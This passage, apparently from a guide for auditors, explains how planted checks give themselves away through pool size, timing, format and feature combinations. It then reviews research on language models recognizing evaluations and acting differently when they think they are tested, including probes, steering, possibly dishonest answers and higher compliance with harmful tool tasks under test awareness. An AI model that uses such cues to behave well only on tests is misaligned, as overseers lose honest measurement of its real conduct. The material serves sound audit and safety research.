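Checks take a lot of work to prepare, so supervisors reuse them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* warns that when the pool of gold questions is small, workers may see the same ones repeatedly and flag them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that the pool's limited size alone can expose the gold questions. Even realistic checks can therefore be recognized if there are too few of them.

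The pool of checks has to be large enough that each check appears no more often than a real task. Suppose a company has 2,000 tasks and wants three judgments on each, or 6,000 judgments in all. If it adds one check judgment for every nine real ones, workers will judge checks about 667 times. With a pool of 100 checks, each check appears about 6.7 times, while each real task appears three times. To show each check only three times, the company needs 667/3, or about 222 checks.

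In general, if there are N real tasks and one check for every m of them, the pool needs

N / m

checks. The number of judgments per task drops out, because asking for more judgments increases the appearances of checks and real tasks in the same proportion. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to a hundred golden questions, but no fixed number is right for every project. A hundred are enough for 900 real tasks at one check per nine, but fewer than half of what the company with 2,000 tasks needs.

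The number of repeats each worker sees matters as well as the average number of appearances. A worker who handles 1,000 of the 2,000 tasks will see about 111 checks. With a pool of 100, at least 11 of those must be repeats, although the worker never sees a real task twice. A pool of 222 is large enough to avoid repeats, but only if the software tracks which checks each worker has seen. If it draws each check at random, more than 20 of the 111 will still be repeats.

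Supervisors can also make checks recognizable by keeping the same pool too long. If the company receives 2,000 new tasks every month, the same checks keep appearing among new real tasks. The N in the formula must therefore include all the real tasks received while the pool is in use. For a pool used for one year, N is 24,000, which requires about 2,667 checks.

The company could instead lower the audit rate. With one check for every 19 real tasks, it would need only about 105 checks per month, but the loss needed to deter skipping would double from 10g to 20g. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb that the number of checks a worker answers should equal the square root of the number of labels they provide, so a worker who provides 900 labels would answer 30 checks. That rule is meant for estimating a worker's accuracy, and it doesn't set the size of the pool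 or guarantee deterrence. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) cautions against using only a few gold questions in a large batch.

### Timing

A check that is identical to a real task can still be recognized by when it arrives. Air pollution monitoring in the United States is an extreme example, because the timetable is public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, which costs about half as much as daily monitoring. It publishes the coming year's calendar on its website. The monitoring days rotate through the week, so they give a fair sample of the year's air as long as nobody reacts to the schedule.

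In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) tested whether anybody pollutes less on the one day in six when some air monitors run. The monitors record nothing on the other five days, so he used satellite measurements of particles in the air above 1,193 monitoring sites on this schedule from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth.

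Several comparisons make an innocent explanation unlikely. Zou found no such gap at sites that measured every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared, although the calendar continued. Pollution rose on the days when the site would have measured it and changed little on the others. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution for the measurement rather than moving it to another day.

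Everyone could tell with certainty which days were monitored, but the average response was small. The response was more than 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. Local governments, which face penalties if their county violates the standard, may have contributed to this response. They were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, though this accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. An auditor who looks for a timing effect only in the overall average may miss it, and should also look separately at periods when participants had the most to lose.

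Monitoring more often may help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Zou found signs of a response at some of those sites, so a predictable schedule can remain a problem even when audits are twice as frequent.

Many supervisors plant checks on a predictable schedule out of habit. Quality staff may upload checks during office hours while customers send requests around the clock. The software may also insert a check at every tenth position, so a worker who identifies one check knows where all the others are.

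The auditor can find such patterns by counting the tasks from each check to the next. If every task independently has a 10% chance of being a check, one check in ten will directly follow another, and about 12% of the gaps will be longer than 20 tasks. If all the gaps are between 8 and 12 tasks, the placement is far too regular to be random. The auditor should repeat the count for each worker, because an order that is random across the whole project may be regular for one person.

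Participants may also influence when a check takes place. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found groups of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. A crowd worker who returns a task unanswered, or an analyst who passes a case to a colleague, can avoid a check in a similar way. The auditor should therefore include unfinished tasks in the comparison to see whether participants abandon checks more or less often than real work.

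### Several weak cues together

Features that reveal little individually can together give a check away. Suppose checks are twice as likely as real tasks to be short, twice as likely to arrive in office hours and three times as likely to come from a new sender. If these features occur independently among the checks and among the real tasks, all three occur together 12 times as often among checks. At an audit rate of 5%, a task with all three has about a 39% chance of being a check. Software can use such combinations to recognize a test. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's diesel software turned the full emissions controls on only during an emissions test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized the test from inputs including steering-wheel position, speed,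 engine running time and air pressure.

To look for revealing combinations of features, the auditor can train a simple classifier on half of the task list and test how well it picks out the checks in the other half. All copies of a repeated check must go into the same half, or the classifier may succeed by memorizing them. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the recorded features give checks away. An AUROC near 0.5 is less informative, because participants may be using a feature the auditor didn't record.

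### A checklist for the auditor

The auditor can get most of the data they need from ordinary work records, as long as the supervisor marks which tasks were checks and keeps the records of unfinished tasks.

| Cue | Data to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A model's certainty or fresh staff ratings for checks and real tasks | No checks among the hardest fifth of tasks |
| Kind of task | Subject, source and type of request | A kind of real task with no planted counterpart |
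| Content | Contents of each task and the combinations in which they occur | Combinations that are useful for testing but rare in real work |
| Format | Complete tasks as the participant receives them, with packaging, paperwork and file details | Labels, wording or visual flaws found mainly in checks |
| Repetition across the project | Number of appearances of every task over the life of the pool | Checks appear more often than real tasks; pool smaller than N/m |
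| Repetition for one worker | Full task history of each worker | Workers see checks twice but real tasks only once |
| Timing | Time of arrival and position in each worker's sequence | Regular gaps, or checks concentrated at certain hours |
| Avoidance | Skipped, returned, reassigned and expired tasks | Different rates of abandonment for checks and real tasks |
| Combinations | All of the above in one table, with checks marked | A classifier picks out checks it has not seen before |

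## Testing whether a language model can tell checks from real work

A classifier trained on a task list can use only the features the auditor recorded. When the participant is a language model, the supervisor can also ask the participant which tasks are checks. Asking a crowd worker would make the worker look for checks for the rest of the job. A language model normally does not remember the question unless someone stores the conversation or trains the model on it. The supervisor can therefore question one copy about hundreds of tasks and put another copy to work.

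### Asking the model

The supervisor collects transcripts, which are complete records of what a model received and how it replied, from both tests and real use. The supervisor then shows them to the model one at a time and asks whether each came from a test. The answers give each transcript a score. AUROC is the share of all possible pairs of one test transcript and one real transcript in which the test transcript scores higher, counting each tie as half. If two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the test transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

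*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, applies this procedure to 12 language models. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, which make 137,529 pairs. The tests come from 29 benchmarks (published sets of test tasks), including several that developers use before releasing a model. The real transcripts are mostly coding sessions and chats that users have made public. A few of the "real" labels are debatable. For example, 20 transcripts come from people who were trying to provoke a model into bad behavior, and a model that labels these as tests loses points.

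Li and colleagues wrote or borrowed 20 two-choice questions to put to the models. Seventeen ask more or less directly whether the transcript is a test. The other three are indirect, and one asks whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

The final measurement uses at most five of the 20 questions for each model. To choose them, the researchers try all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and keep the combination with the highest AUROC. Because some combinations will do well by luck, they then test the chosen combination on other transcripts. In these tests, the AUROC was about 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.82 for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

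On the full collection, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

| Developer | Models, older to newer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four other developers | Four models with downloadable weights | 0.78 to 0.81 |

Each company's newest model did better than its oldest. Anthropic's improvement may be due as much to model size as to release date, because Haiku is its line of small models. The newest models in the table came out in March 2026, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

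The method comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on "agentic" transcripts, in which a model uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task.

Needham and colleagues showed every model the same stored transcripts. Li and colleagues instead had each model produce new replies to the tests, so that it judged its own behavior. They also added newer benchmarks and more varied real conversations, and replaced the fixed set of five questions with a set chosen for each model. They dropped a question that assumed real requests always come from a human, since they can also come from software such as a company's email-sorting program. Because of these changes, the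 rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure how much models have improved.

Needham and colleagues also tested people, but later papers disagree about how well those people did. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human AUROC of about 0.92, while *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The figures may describe different parts of the data, since Nayan and colleagues used only the chat transcripts. If so, it is unclear whether the best models now do better than people.

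A supervisor can and should run the same procedure on an audit's own checks, because published benchmarks may be much easier or harder to recognize than those checks. Li and colleagues estimate that repeating their main experiments would cost about $2,600 in model fees. The number of checks is usually a bigger limit than the cost. With 50 checks and 500 real tasks, a model that guesses at random will get an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of trials, so a score of 0.55 is no evidence of recognition.

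### What distorts the measurement

A transcript contains a model's replies as well as a user's requests, and the replies affect how real it looks. Li and colleagues showed this with coding sessions by six models. Each model judged about 50 sessions from every model, including itself. All the sessions were real, so the correct score was always zero. The average was 0.41 for sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, about 0.53 for the GPT models and 0.60 for the Gemini models. Every judge, including those from other companies, found the Claude sessions the most realistic.

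Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, so the mix of writers can change which judge appears best at recognizing tests. A judge looks better if Claude wrote most of the real transcripts it sees, because those are easy to tell from tests, and worse if Gemini wrote most of them.

The groups might differ because users bring different tasks to different models. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting each session down to the user's first message and the reply, then discarding the reply and having each judge write its own. Without the original replies, the gap between the most and least test-like groups shrank from 0.147 to 0.096, and the order changed. Claude's sessions had looked the most real, but its users' requests alone looked the most like tests. Writing style was therefore the main cause of the original gap, though not the only one.

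Li and colleagues tried to remove the original writer's influence by deleting the end of real conversations and having the model under test rewrite it, which is also one way to build tests from production traffic. The original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance when they replaced the last one, three, five and nine messages, with no steady decline as they replaced more. This may be because the earlier replies are still there and the user's later messages respond to them.

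Li and colleagues therefore advise using real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge. When there are too few, they apply a statistical correction that moves each group of real transcripts slightly toward the score pattern of the judge's own family. The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it close to the AUROC from same-family transcripts. Part of that gain may be an artifact. With at most five questions, a score can take only six values, so many tests and real transcripts tie. The correction shifts only the real transcripts' scores, and even a tiny downward shift turns a tie into a correct ranking. The figures in the table above are uncorrected.

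The choice of questions also affects AUROC. Needham and colleagues picked their five because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Using that set for every model lowered AUROC for three of the six models, by as much as 0.08. One question belonged to the best set for five of the six models but was no better than chance for GPT-5.4. A supervisor who tries one question and gets an AUROC near 0.5 therefore has little evidence that the model can't tell checks from real work.

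GPT-5.4's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The transcripts came from two benchmarks, one of programming problems and one of office work. GPT-5.4 almost never chose measurement when asked whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark about nine times in ten or more. The instructions for one office task, building a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that line as decisive evidence of measurement, but GPT-5.4 called the task practical on the grounds that real work also gets reviewed.

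Finally, a model may be responding to format alone. Devbunova built a dataset to separate format from purpose. It contains ordinary benchmark questions and chat requests, test items in a conversational style, and real chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues tested 32 models with downloadable weights on these prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 for the best model on Needham and colleagues' chats. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which labeled nearly everything in benchmark format a test regardless of purpose, fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

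Such a result is disappointing for a researcher who wants to know whether models understand that they are being tested. It shouldn't reassure an auditor much, because if the checks in an audit really do differ in format from the real tasks, a participant can pick them out just as well by format alone. The auditor can use the experiment to learn what to repair. Rewriting some real tasks in the format of the checks and asking the model again shows how much of the recognition would disappear if the formats matched.

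### Converting AUROC into audit terms

The deterrence condition uses t and f, the shares of checks and of real tasks that look planted. To get them from an AUROC, the supervisor has to assume something about how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the scores of checks and real tasks both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the average check scores d standard deviations higher than the average real task. The difference between a random check's score and a random real task's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

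AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For an AUROC of 0.89, d is about 1.73.

Suppose the participant skips only tasks that score below a threshold, set so that just 5% of the checks fall below it. The threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations below the average check and 0.09 above the average real task, so about 54% of real tasks fall below it. In the earlier notation, t is 0.95 and f is 0.46.

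In a batch of 1,000 tasks with 50 checks, an average of 2.5 checks and 509 real tasks fall below the threshold. Each of those tasks has about a 0.5% chance of being a check, compared with 5% without recognition, so L has to exceed 205g instead of 20g.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values. The threshold always lets through 5% of the checks, and the audit rate is 5%.

| AUROC | Real tasks below the threshold | Chance that such a task is a check | L must exceed |
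|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no recognition) | 5% | 5% | 20g |
| 0.76 (lowest in EvalDetectBench) | 26% | 1.0% | 100g |
| 0.89 (highest in EvalDetectBench) | 54% | 0.5% | 205g |
| 0.95 (Needham and colleagues' best agentic result) | 75% | 0.3% | 287g |

The participant can also choose a different threshold and skip the tasks that score below it. At an AUROC of 0.89, it can skip 81% of the real tasks and 20% of the checks, and each skipped task has a 1.3% chance of being a check. This is almost the same as the earlier example with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. A more cautious participant could skip 28% of the real tasks and only 1% of the checks, and each skipped task would have a 0.2% chance of being a check.

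These figures are rough. Scores that can take only six values don't follow a normal distribution, and a participant can't place a threshold at exactly 5%. In EvalDetectBench the scores also cluster near the maximum, and on many benchmarks the leading models answered "test" to nearly every question. AUROC alone also doesn't determine the shape of the distribution, as the earlier example of the night photographs showed. A supervisor who has run the procedure on an audit's own checks can count how many checks and real tasks fall below each possible score instead of assuming a normal distribution.

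### What asking cannot show

Li and colleagues treat how well a model tells tests from real use when asked as an upper limit on how well it does so unprompted. They reason that a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed unprompted. This is sensible, but the limit can be too low if the questions are poorly chosen or the model answers dishonestly.

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may also change its answer, because, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a question about tests is itself a sign of a test. If the question raises every transcript's score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the question may make an ambiguous real request look suspicious without changing the score of an obvious test. Nayan and colleagues found something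 similar when they added an instruction telling the model that it was being tested. AUROC fell for 21 of 35 models and rose for the other 14, with changes ranging from −0.10 to +0.08.

Dishonesty is harder to deal with. A model that recognizes tests might hide the fact, much as an analyst in Houston might have kept quiet about a suspicious sample. Li and colleagues say that neither they nor anyone before them has tested whether models answer such questions honestly. A high score is still good evidence that a model can recognize tests, because it can't get an AUROC of 0.89 by pretending. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, since the model may have given random answers on purpose.

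The model also judges a finished transcript, whereas a participant has to decide during the task. The transcript of a long coding session may look real because the user makes an irritated correction near the end, but a participant deciding whether to cut corners in the third step hasn't seen that correction yet. The supervisor can reduce this problem by showing the model each transcript only up to the point where the participant could first misbehave. The model would still lack what a participant learns over a series of tasks, such as that the same file has appeared twice.

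A model that can recognize a test when asked may never, during ordinary work, consider whether it is being tested. To find out whether it does so unprompted, a supervisor has to look at what happens during the task.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they remark that the task looks like a test. Supervisors can search for such remarks, usually by having a second language model read the reasoning. They don't have to mention tests to the model being checked, and they can often find the clue in the remark and then remove it from the task.

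How often models make such remarks varies widely. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussed being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. Models that don't write out their reasoning made such remarks in under 1% of runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

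Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found much lower rates in six models with downloadable weights. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and collected three responses to each. GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 (no sign that the model took the prompt for a test) to 3 (the model changed its answer because of it). The share of responses with any such sign ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. No model explicitly mentioned a test, or adapted to one, in more than 0.2% of its responses.

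Such rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the model that rates the responses. Heidari and colleagues first told GPT-5.4 to count only remarks about being evaluated or watched, and to choose the lower rating when in doubt. They then had it rate the responses again from 0 to 100, explaining only what the two ends of the scale meant. For the trained versions of the Olmo3 models, the share of responses rated above zero rose from 3–6% to 57–67%.

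The researchers read 80 of the responses that scored zero under the strict instructions and 75 or higher under the loose ones. Only four mentioned a test. In one of the others, the model was playing a supermarket manager whose boss wanted him to blame the store's closure on crime in the area rather than lack of money, and it was working out what to tell a customer. Under the loose instructions, GPT-5.4 had rated this reasoning about a role as awareness of a test. Even a phrase like "testing me" can be ambiguous, since the model may mean that a reporter in the story is testing its resolve. Heidari and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.4's ratings with those of human readers, so a supervisor who uses this method should read a sample by hand.

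The strict count is still only a lower limit on recognition, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a newer model than the studies above, uses a related category, "verbalized metagaming", for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures must be read alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

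### Probing the activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A supervisor who can run the model on their own computers can also examine these numbers with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns them into a score. If the probe gives tests and real requests different scores, the activations contain information that separates the two, regardless of what the model writes.

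Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Within each pair the task is the same, but one prompt presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. They subtracted the activations for the evaluator's version from those for the user's version and averaged the differences over the 16 pairs. This gives a direction v in the space of activations, which they scaled to length 1. The score of any new prompt x, with activations a(x), is

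s(x) = a(x) · v

A high score means that the prompt resembles the "real user" versions, and a low score that it resembles the "evaluator" versions.

They then applied the probe to 100 MASK prompts and 100 real requests to ChatGPT. In each of the six models, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best of several dozen layers inflates this figure somewhat, but luck doesn't fully explain it, because probes with a random direction stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. The signal also varied by layer and model. In Nemotron3-49B it appeared only in the earliest layers, and in several layers of the Olmo3 models the AUROC fell below 0.5.

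As Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, MASK prompts and ChatGPT requests differ in topic, style and length, and a probe can separate them by any of these. Their matched pairs make this explanation less likely but can't exclude it, so the evidence doesn't show that these models recognized the tests and kept quiet.

Devbunova shows how badly format can mislead a probe. She trained one on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using benchmark questions as the tests and chat requests as real use. It identified 98.8% of the benchmark questions, but it also labeled 94.5% of real requests as tests when they were rewritten as benchmark questions, and it missed every test item in a conversational style. When she trained a new probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, it mislabeled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This suggests that the activations contain some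 information besides format. That information might be trivial, because all the conversational test items came from a single dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognize.

Two probes can also give conflicting results on the same kind of material. Nguyen and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.3 70B that reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. It classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four deception-testing sets as tests. Neither of Devbunova's probes classified any prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as a test. The models and prompts were different, but a supervisor who had tried only one of these probes would have reached a very different conclusion about safety tests depending on which one it was.

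A probe's score may also have little to do with what the model writes. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score for each MASK prompt with GPT-5.4's rating of the responses. The rank correlation (0 for unrelated scores, 1 or −1 for a perfect match) stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every model and layer. For four of the six models, the probe did no better than a random direction. But this comparison could hardly have shown a strong link, because more than nine in ten ratings were zero and every prompt came from the same benchmark, which left little variation to predict.

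Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 400 prompts for probing and asking, which makes the gap between them easier to interpret. The probe worked best on Llama 3.2 1B, with an AUROC of 0.873, yet that model's answers were right only 51% of the time, and 40% of its replies were not usable answers. Gemma 2 2B had a weaker probe result, 0.756, but got 77% of the answers right. Very small models may be bad at answering questions about information they contain. Nayan and colleagues found a similar gap when they reworded prompts. Their probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 even where the models' answers fell below chance.

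A supervisor who moves an audit to a larger or smaller model has to measure recognition again, because a model's size does not reliably predict it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claimed that recognition scales predictably with size after probing 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected that those models had seen the test data in training. Manek tested the same family, Qwen 2.5, and found no sign of memorized prompts. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered after that. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily with size, from 0.756 to 0.586.

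## Finding out whether recognition changes behavior

A participant that can recognize every check may still do all its tasks the same way. Recognition harms an audit only if it leads the participant to take more care on the checks, less care on the other tasks, or both.

Let b₁ be the rate of bad work on checks the participant recognizes, b₀ the rate on checks it does not recognize, and r the share it recognizes. The audit then reports a rate of

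r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₀

If r is 60%, b₁ is 1% and b₀ is 6%, the audit measures a rate of 3%. If the participant treats real tasks like unrecognized checks, its true rate on real work is 6%, twice the measured rate. When b₁ equals b₀, recognition does not bias the audit, however large r is. When b₁ is larger than b₀, the audit overstates the true rate. The correction formula given earlier assumes that b₁ is zero, which an experiment can test.

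The experiment compares how participants do on the same checks when they know the checks are tests and when they don't. Suppose a supervisor sends 200 checks through the ordinary intake and labels a random half "test". If participants pass 98 of the labeled checks and 90 of the others, the label raises the pass rate by an estimated 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 14.5. To find out whether real work suffers, the supervisor has to redo a random sample of real tasks from participants who know which tasks are checks and from participants who don't.

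### Laboratories that knew which samples were tests

The clearest evidence that people act on recognition comes from American medical laboratories in the 1970s. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) ran a program that mailed them samples with known contents, announced as tests. LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977), in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, compared the results with those on disguised samples. They prepared urine containing drugs, to resemble samples from addicts, and sent it to hospital administrators and officials of methadone centers, who forwarded it to their usual laboratories as patients' specimens. The same laboratories received identical samples through the announced program. Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), who review this literature in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, report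 that the laboratories found a larger share of the drugs in the announced samples in every possible comparison.

Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, compared laboratories' scores on announced tests and disguised samples, using CDC data from 1978 to 1980. The disguised samples covered the monitoring of medicines, drugs of abuse, routine blood chemistry and lead in blood. They reached the laboratories by the usual routes for patients' samples, with invented paperwork, and the analysts did not know they were being tested this way. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on the announced tests, but their scores on the disguised ones were at least 27 percentage points lower. The CDC rated every laboratory's performance on the disguised samples unacceptable.

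Boone and colleagues attributed the difference to special treatment. Laboratories gave the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analyzed them repeatedly, or sent them to another laboratory. A 1988 survey cited by Peterson and Gaensslen found similar habits, such as testing the sample immediately after calibrating the instrument or waiting until conditions were ideal. Laboratories can do this without deliberately neglecting patients, but they cannot treat every patient's sample this way, so scores on announced samples measure a service that patients do not get. Federal guidelines now require laboratories to attest that they give test samples no special treatment, so the supervisor is again relying on the laboratory's word.

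Special treatment may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample differs from a mailed one in other ways. It passes through collection, transport and data entry, where something can go wrong before any analyst sees it. A doctor's request may also leave the choice of method open, and the laboratory may choose a cheaper, less sensitive one. Peterson and Gaensslen mention this as a possible cause of the many missed drugs. These errors belong in the score if a supervisor wants to know how well patients are served, but they confuse a comparison meant to show what recognition does. For that purpose, it is better to send all the checks through the same intake and then label a random half of them.

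Later comparisons found much smaller gaps. The table gives the share of correct results in several of the studies that Peterson and Gaensslen review.

| Tests | Announced | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, CDC data from 1973 to 1980 | 100% | 36% to 60% |
| Five drugs of abuse in urine, announced in 1987, disguised in 1989 | 99.2% | 97% |
| HIV, laboratories testing for the US Army, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |
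| HIV, divided specimens, 1996 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the 1996 study, laboratories received two parts of the same specimen, one disguised as a patient's sample and the other announced as a test. Among 6,967 pairs, laboratories got only the disguised part wrong in 14, only the announced part wrong in nine, and both wrong in two. If recognition made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to nine would still occur about 40% of the time.

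Peterson and Gaensslen suggest that better technology and higher standards closed the gap. That is plausible, since an analyst has little room to try harder when a machine does most of the analysis. But "little or no difference" depends on the measure. In the urine tests of 1987 and 1989, accuracy fell by about two points, while the share of drugs that laboratories missed nearly tripled, from 0.8% to 2.36%. The comparison is also loose because the rounds were two years apart.

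Averages can hide a few participants who behave very differently. In a 1996 study of blood lead, 22 laboratories analyzed 828 samples from cows and goats that had eaten lead salts. Most laboratories did about equally well on announced and disguised samples, but six scored above the 80% pass mark on the announced samples and below it on the disguised ones. Two of those six had gaps of more than 35 points. An auditor who looked only at the average would have passed all six. Zou's air pollution data showed the same pattern.

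### Workers who know which questions are gold

Workers who know which questions are checks need not neglect the rest. When Checco and colleagues told paid crowd workers which labeling questions were gold, the workers did not neglect the others, and mean page accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. A short experiment like this may miss what happens after a worker has spent weeks on a job and learned what the company lets pass.

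Visible checks can even improve work. In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk drew boxes around every face in a photograph, and some photographs contained 14 faces. Accuracy dropped markedly as the number of faces rose. Gold questions marked as such, with feedback, were the only standard practice that improved the work. Paying per face did not help, even though workers paid a fixed amount per photograph earn least per minute on the crowded ones. Paying bonuses afterwards, splitting the task into smaller ones, and letting one worker improve on another's boxes did not help either.

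The researchers then varied when the marked questions appeared and what consequences workers faced for their answers. Testing workers both at the start and at intervals sustained quality better than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The best version adjusted the testing during the work and based the consequences on tiers of performance. It was 7.5% more accurate than work without marked questions and 5.7% more accurate than the basic version, which implies that the basic version alone improved accuracy by only about 2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the schedule and the consequences rather than from feedback itself.

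An earlier study that the paper cites found that training workers on their mistakes had a larger effect, improving performance by 5% and reducing the time taken by 40% across four kinds of task. But every question in that study was a gold question, which is impractical in real work. Feedback can also bias workers toward the examples the supervisor chose.

A supervisor can use marked questions for teaching and hidden ones for measuring, in the same batch. The score on the marked questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the work, for the same reason as the score on a mailed sample in the CDC program. The hidden questions show whether the teaching has carried over to the rest of the work. If accuracy rises only on the marked questions, workers have learned to be more careful only when they can see that a question is a check.

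### Changing what a language model takes the task to be

With a language model, the supervisor can repeat the same task hundreds of times and change one thing. The simplest experiment compares runs in which the model voices a suspicion that it is being tested with runs in which it doesn't. It is also the least reliable, because the tasks that provoke suspicion differ from the others in other ways too. For example, a request for a phishing email is more suspicious than a request for a slanted press release, but it is also more harmful, so a model may refuse it more often for that reason alone.

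Adding or removing a cue in the prompt is better, but the cue may change the task itself as well as whether the model recognizes it as a test. For example, a forged transcript from "Test University" looks like part of a test, but it would also deceive fewer people than one from a real university.

*Steering* avoids this by changing the model instead of the prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to being tested, strengthen or suppress it, and compare the model's behavior on identical prompts. Like probing, steering requires access to the model's internals.

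Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, applied it to three models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair were identical except that one named a plausible website or organization and the other named an obviously fictitious one, such as an address containing the word "mock". A second language model then copied out passages of the models' written reasoning in which they voiced suspicion of a test and, from other responses, passages in which they simply worked on the task.

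For each passage, Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the model's activations and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. On passages it had not seen, the probe was right between 92.7% and 95.4% of the time, depending on the model. They then looked for the 800 rows in the model's weight matrices that pointed most nearly in the probe's "suspicious" direction m, and changed each row w to

w + αm

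A positive α makes the model reason about tests more, and a negative α makes it reason about them less. QwQ voiced suspicion in 17.7% of its responses to the harmful requests before the edit, in 57.9% after an edit toward awareness, and in 0.8% after an edit away from it. The edits also worked on HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests not used to train the probe.

To test whether behavior changed too, the researchers wrote 150 new pairs of harmful tasks that a model could carry out only by using a tool, such as a document generator for forging a university transcript. In each pair, one version named a real institution and the other a fictitious one. Software counted a task as carried out if the model filled in the tool's form. The right-hand columns show the share of tasks each model carried out.

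| Model | Edit | Responses voicing suspicion | Tasks with real names | Tasks with fictitious names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | None | 17.7% | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| | Less awareness | 0.8% | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| | More awareness | 57.9% | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | None | 22.9% | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| | Less awareness | 6.2% | 41.8% | 68.0% |
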